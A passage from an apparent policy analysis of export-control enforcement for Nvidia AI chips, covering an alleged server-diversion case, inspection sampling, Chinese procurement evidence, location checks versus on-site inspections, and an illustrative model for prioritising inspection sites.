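2. The defendants had the servers sent on to China, and kept dummy servers in Southeast Asia to show to inspectors.
3. When Commerce Department officials planned an inspection of their own, the defendants got the dummies ready again.
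4. Sun and a broker used a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial-number stickers from genuine server boxes, then stuck them on the dummies. Surveillance cameras recorded them, according to eWeek's *Super Micro Execs Charged in $2.5B Scheme to Ship Nvidia AI Servers*.

BIS helped lead the investigation. Police arrested Liaw and Sun, while Chang remained a fugitive.

A court has accepted only part of this story so far. Sun pleaded guilty in October, which establishes his own guilt (Freifeld, 2026, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). The $2.5 billion is still the prosecutors' figure. Supermicro says it is not a defendant (Supermicro, 2026, *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office*).

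If the allegations are true, an inspector who counted the boxes and compared their stickers with the sales records would have found nothing wrong. The footage reveals the trick, but an agency can't expect to have cameras in every warehouse. A better inspection would open some of the servers and switch them on. If a fraction *f* of the servers are dummies and the inspector tests *n* of them at random, then roughly:

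chance of finding at least one dummy = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

If a tenth of the servers are dummies, testing 29 at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one, and if nearly all of them are, testing one or two is enough. An inspector could also have an H100 sign a message, or check that an A100 runs a standard program at the right speed.

Surprise visits would also help. The auditors who reviewed the checks on Russia and Belarus found that BIS specialists notify foreign governments, companies or both before a visit. BIS often needs a host government's consent, but a week's warning gives a smuggler time to prepare a warehouse. Video inspections are cheaper, but Avellar warns that they are easier to stage, possibly with AI-generated footage.

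Other prosecutions have begun before the chips left the United States. In the Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle*, prosecutors allege that three people tried to buy millions of dollars' worth of chips from a California hardware company and ship them to China through Thailand. Such a case can stop a sale, but it reveals older shipments only if the defendants had smuggled chips before.

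### Evidence from Chinese buyers

Investigators can also trace chips back from their buyers. C4ADS found 56 restricted Nvidia chips in Chinese procurement records, which cost $1.7 million in total, or about $30,000 each. The buyers were universities and institutes, most with ties to the Chinese government and defence industry, and they got the chips through companies without the usual credentials. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the volume, because it searched only about six months of records and counted only chips that the documents named.

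Chinese procurement records contain more evidence about old chips. Costello (2026), writing for the data company WireScreen, analysed more than 3,800 military and government records and traced 374 companies involved in the purchases. The records listed A100s, H100s, A800s and H800s years after the United States restricted them, and official military procurement channels published many of the notices.

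These records can show the model, the buyer and sometimes the supplier of a chip that no American official could inspect. But a notice that names an H100 doesn't prove that anyone delivered one, and a notice that names an A800 or H800 may refer to a chip that entered China legally before October 2023. The supplier's name is probably the most useful detail, because BIS can restrict that company's future purchases and look for its other customers.

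C4ADS also examined the ownership of Megaspeed, which reportedly imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025, and concluded that some of its ultimate owners may have ties to China. That is a good reason to inspect Megaspeed's data centres, but it isn't evidence that any particular chip left them.

### Are location checks better than inspections?

In a study published in September 2026, CSET found that location checks are more cost-effective than inspections for chips that can respond to the checks. CSET judged each way of locating a chip by four criteria: verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability.

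The researchers considered physical inspections, inspections by mail, video inspections, inventory software and several kinds of remote location check, including GPS. Only physical inspections and ping-based location checks met all four criteria. The other methods all fell short on security, and some also fell short on verifiability or accuracy.

The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, estimating the cost of each method and the number of diverted chips it would detect. Jacob Feldgoise, a co-author, told Tavenner that inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than ping-based checks. This is probably because one network of servers can check millions of chips every day, while an inspector has to travel to each site.

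CSET, however, says ping-based checks have "significant shortcomings" that limit their value and have received too little attention in the debate. A failed check produces only a lead, so CSET would still have inspectors follow it up. The checks should make smuggling more expensive, but Feldgoise says nobody can know how much smuggling that would deter.

The result can't hold for old chips that can't answer a ping. A ping system detects none of these chips when they go missing, however little it costs, so inspection is better value if it has any chance of finding a missing one. About a million A100s and A800s may be unable to answer.

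H100s are a closer call, because researchers have shown that the hardware can respond to location checks. If governments build a network for new chips anyway, adding H100s would cost little and CSET's result should largely hold, as long as owners install the software. If few owners do, inspectors can infer almost nothing from a chip's failure to respond and have to check in person.

IAPS's *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement* estimates that about 70 inspections a month for every million chips would cost $2.5 million a year, or roughly $3,000 per inspection. The same amount would pay for a year of the smallest location network in the earlier estimates, but an agency concerned only with A100s should spend it on inspections.

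CSET recommends letting companies initially choose any method that meets its criteria, while the government tests which methods work. That would suit old chips, because the owner of an A100 could accept inspections instead of waiting for an update that may never come.

### Where should 500 inspections go?

An agency that made 500 inspections of old chips a year, more than a quarter of the number of end-use checks BIS made in fiscal year 2025, could cover about 600,000 chips. This figure scales down an IAPS estimate that 70 visits a month would give a 95% chance of detecting a random chip's diversion within six months, if inspectors visited larger sites more often. If the stock is larger than 600,000 chips, the agency has to set priorities.

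A simple way to rank sites is by the computing power that inspectors can expect to find missing:

expected H100e missing = number of chips × H100e per chip × chance that the chips are gone

Cluster size and chip generation determine how much computing power is at stake. Country and resale history affect the chance that it has gone. The numbers in this example are invented:

| Type of site | Sites | Chips per site | H100e per site | Chance that the chips are gone | Expected H100e missing per visit |
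|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large H100 clusters in Southeast Asia, bought from server makers | 40 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 3% | 120 |
| H100s in Southeast Asia, bought through a reseller | 300 | 400 | 400 | 10% | 40 |
| H100s in Southeast Asia, resold at least twice | 600 | 64 | 64 | 25% | 16 |
| Large H100 clusters in Japan | 60 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 0.3% | 12 |
| A100s in Southeast Asia, resold at least twice | 600 | 64 | 19 | 25% | 5 |

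The agency would visit all 340 sites in the first two rows and use its other 160 visits on H100s resold at least twice. The next table compares this with other ways of choosing, assuming that every visit to a site with missing chips reveals the loss:

| How the agency chooses | Diverted sites found | H100e found missing |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 104 | 9,400 |
| Riskiest sites first (H100s before A100s) | 125 | 8,000 |
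| Largest sites first | 56 | 19,100 |
| Highest expected loss first | 71 | 19,400 |

An agency that visits the riskiest sites first finds the most cases but the least computing power, even less than if it chose sites at random, because the riskiest sites are so small. This order could still be right for an agency that mainly wants to identify suppliers, since each case may lead to one.

Visiting the largest sites first does almost as well as using the full ranking, and the agency doesn't have to guess at risk. But smugglers could respond by keeping their batches small. To guard against this, the agency could use 50 of its 500 visits on sites picked at random from those it would otherwise skip. In this example, that would lower the total by only about 300 H100e, or less than 2%. The random visits would also provide some evidence about the chances in the table, which the agency would have to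 guess at first.

The ranking also depends on the unit used. An agency worried about people running many AI agents might rank chips by memory instead of peak speed, which would give twice-resold 80-gigabyte A100s the same rank as twice-resold H100s.

The example also assumes the agency has a list of sites. For chips that have been through several resellers, making that list could take more work than visiting the sites. CNAS (2025) recommends that chip companies investigate their buyers more thoroughly, require distributors to do the same, and report these efforts to BIS. That would help with future sales, and the companies could also search their records for past sales.

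### How would tracking new chips affect old ones?

If new chips reported their own locations, inspectors could spend more time on old ones. Suppose an agency makes 500 visits, 300 to new chips and 200 to old ones. If tracking cut the visits needed for new chips to 60 follow-ups, the agency could make 440 visits to old chips, more than twice as many as before.

But tracking new chips could also make untracked ones more valuable to smugglers. Suppose a smuggler buys a used H100 for $18,500, spends $3,000 getting it to China and sells it there for $28,000, for a profit of $6,500. If tracking made new chips harder to smuggle and buyers then paid 25% more for an old one, or $35,000, the profit would more than double to $13,500.

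Some of the smuggling that tracking appeared to prevent would then have moved to the second-hand market. Nobody has measured how large this effect would be. The tripling of H200 server prices in a year suggests that prices in China can rise fast when chips are scarce. But the supply of untracked H100s is limited, and they become less attractive as newer chips improve.

An agency could inspect the largest clusters of untracked chips before a tracking rule takes effect. It would then have a recent count to compare with later ones, and could ask an owner to explain any chips that disappeared after prices rose. Once the rule starts, it should also give resold chips higher priority for inspection, because their owners would have more to gain from selling them to a smuggler.
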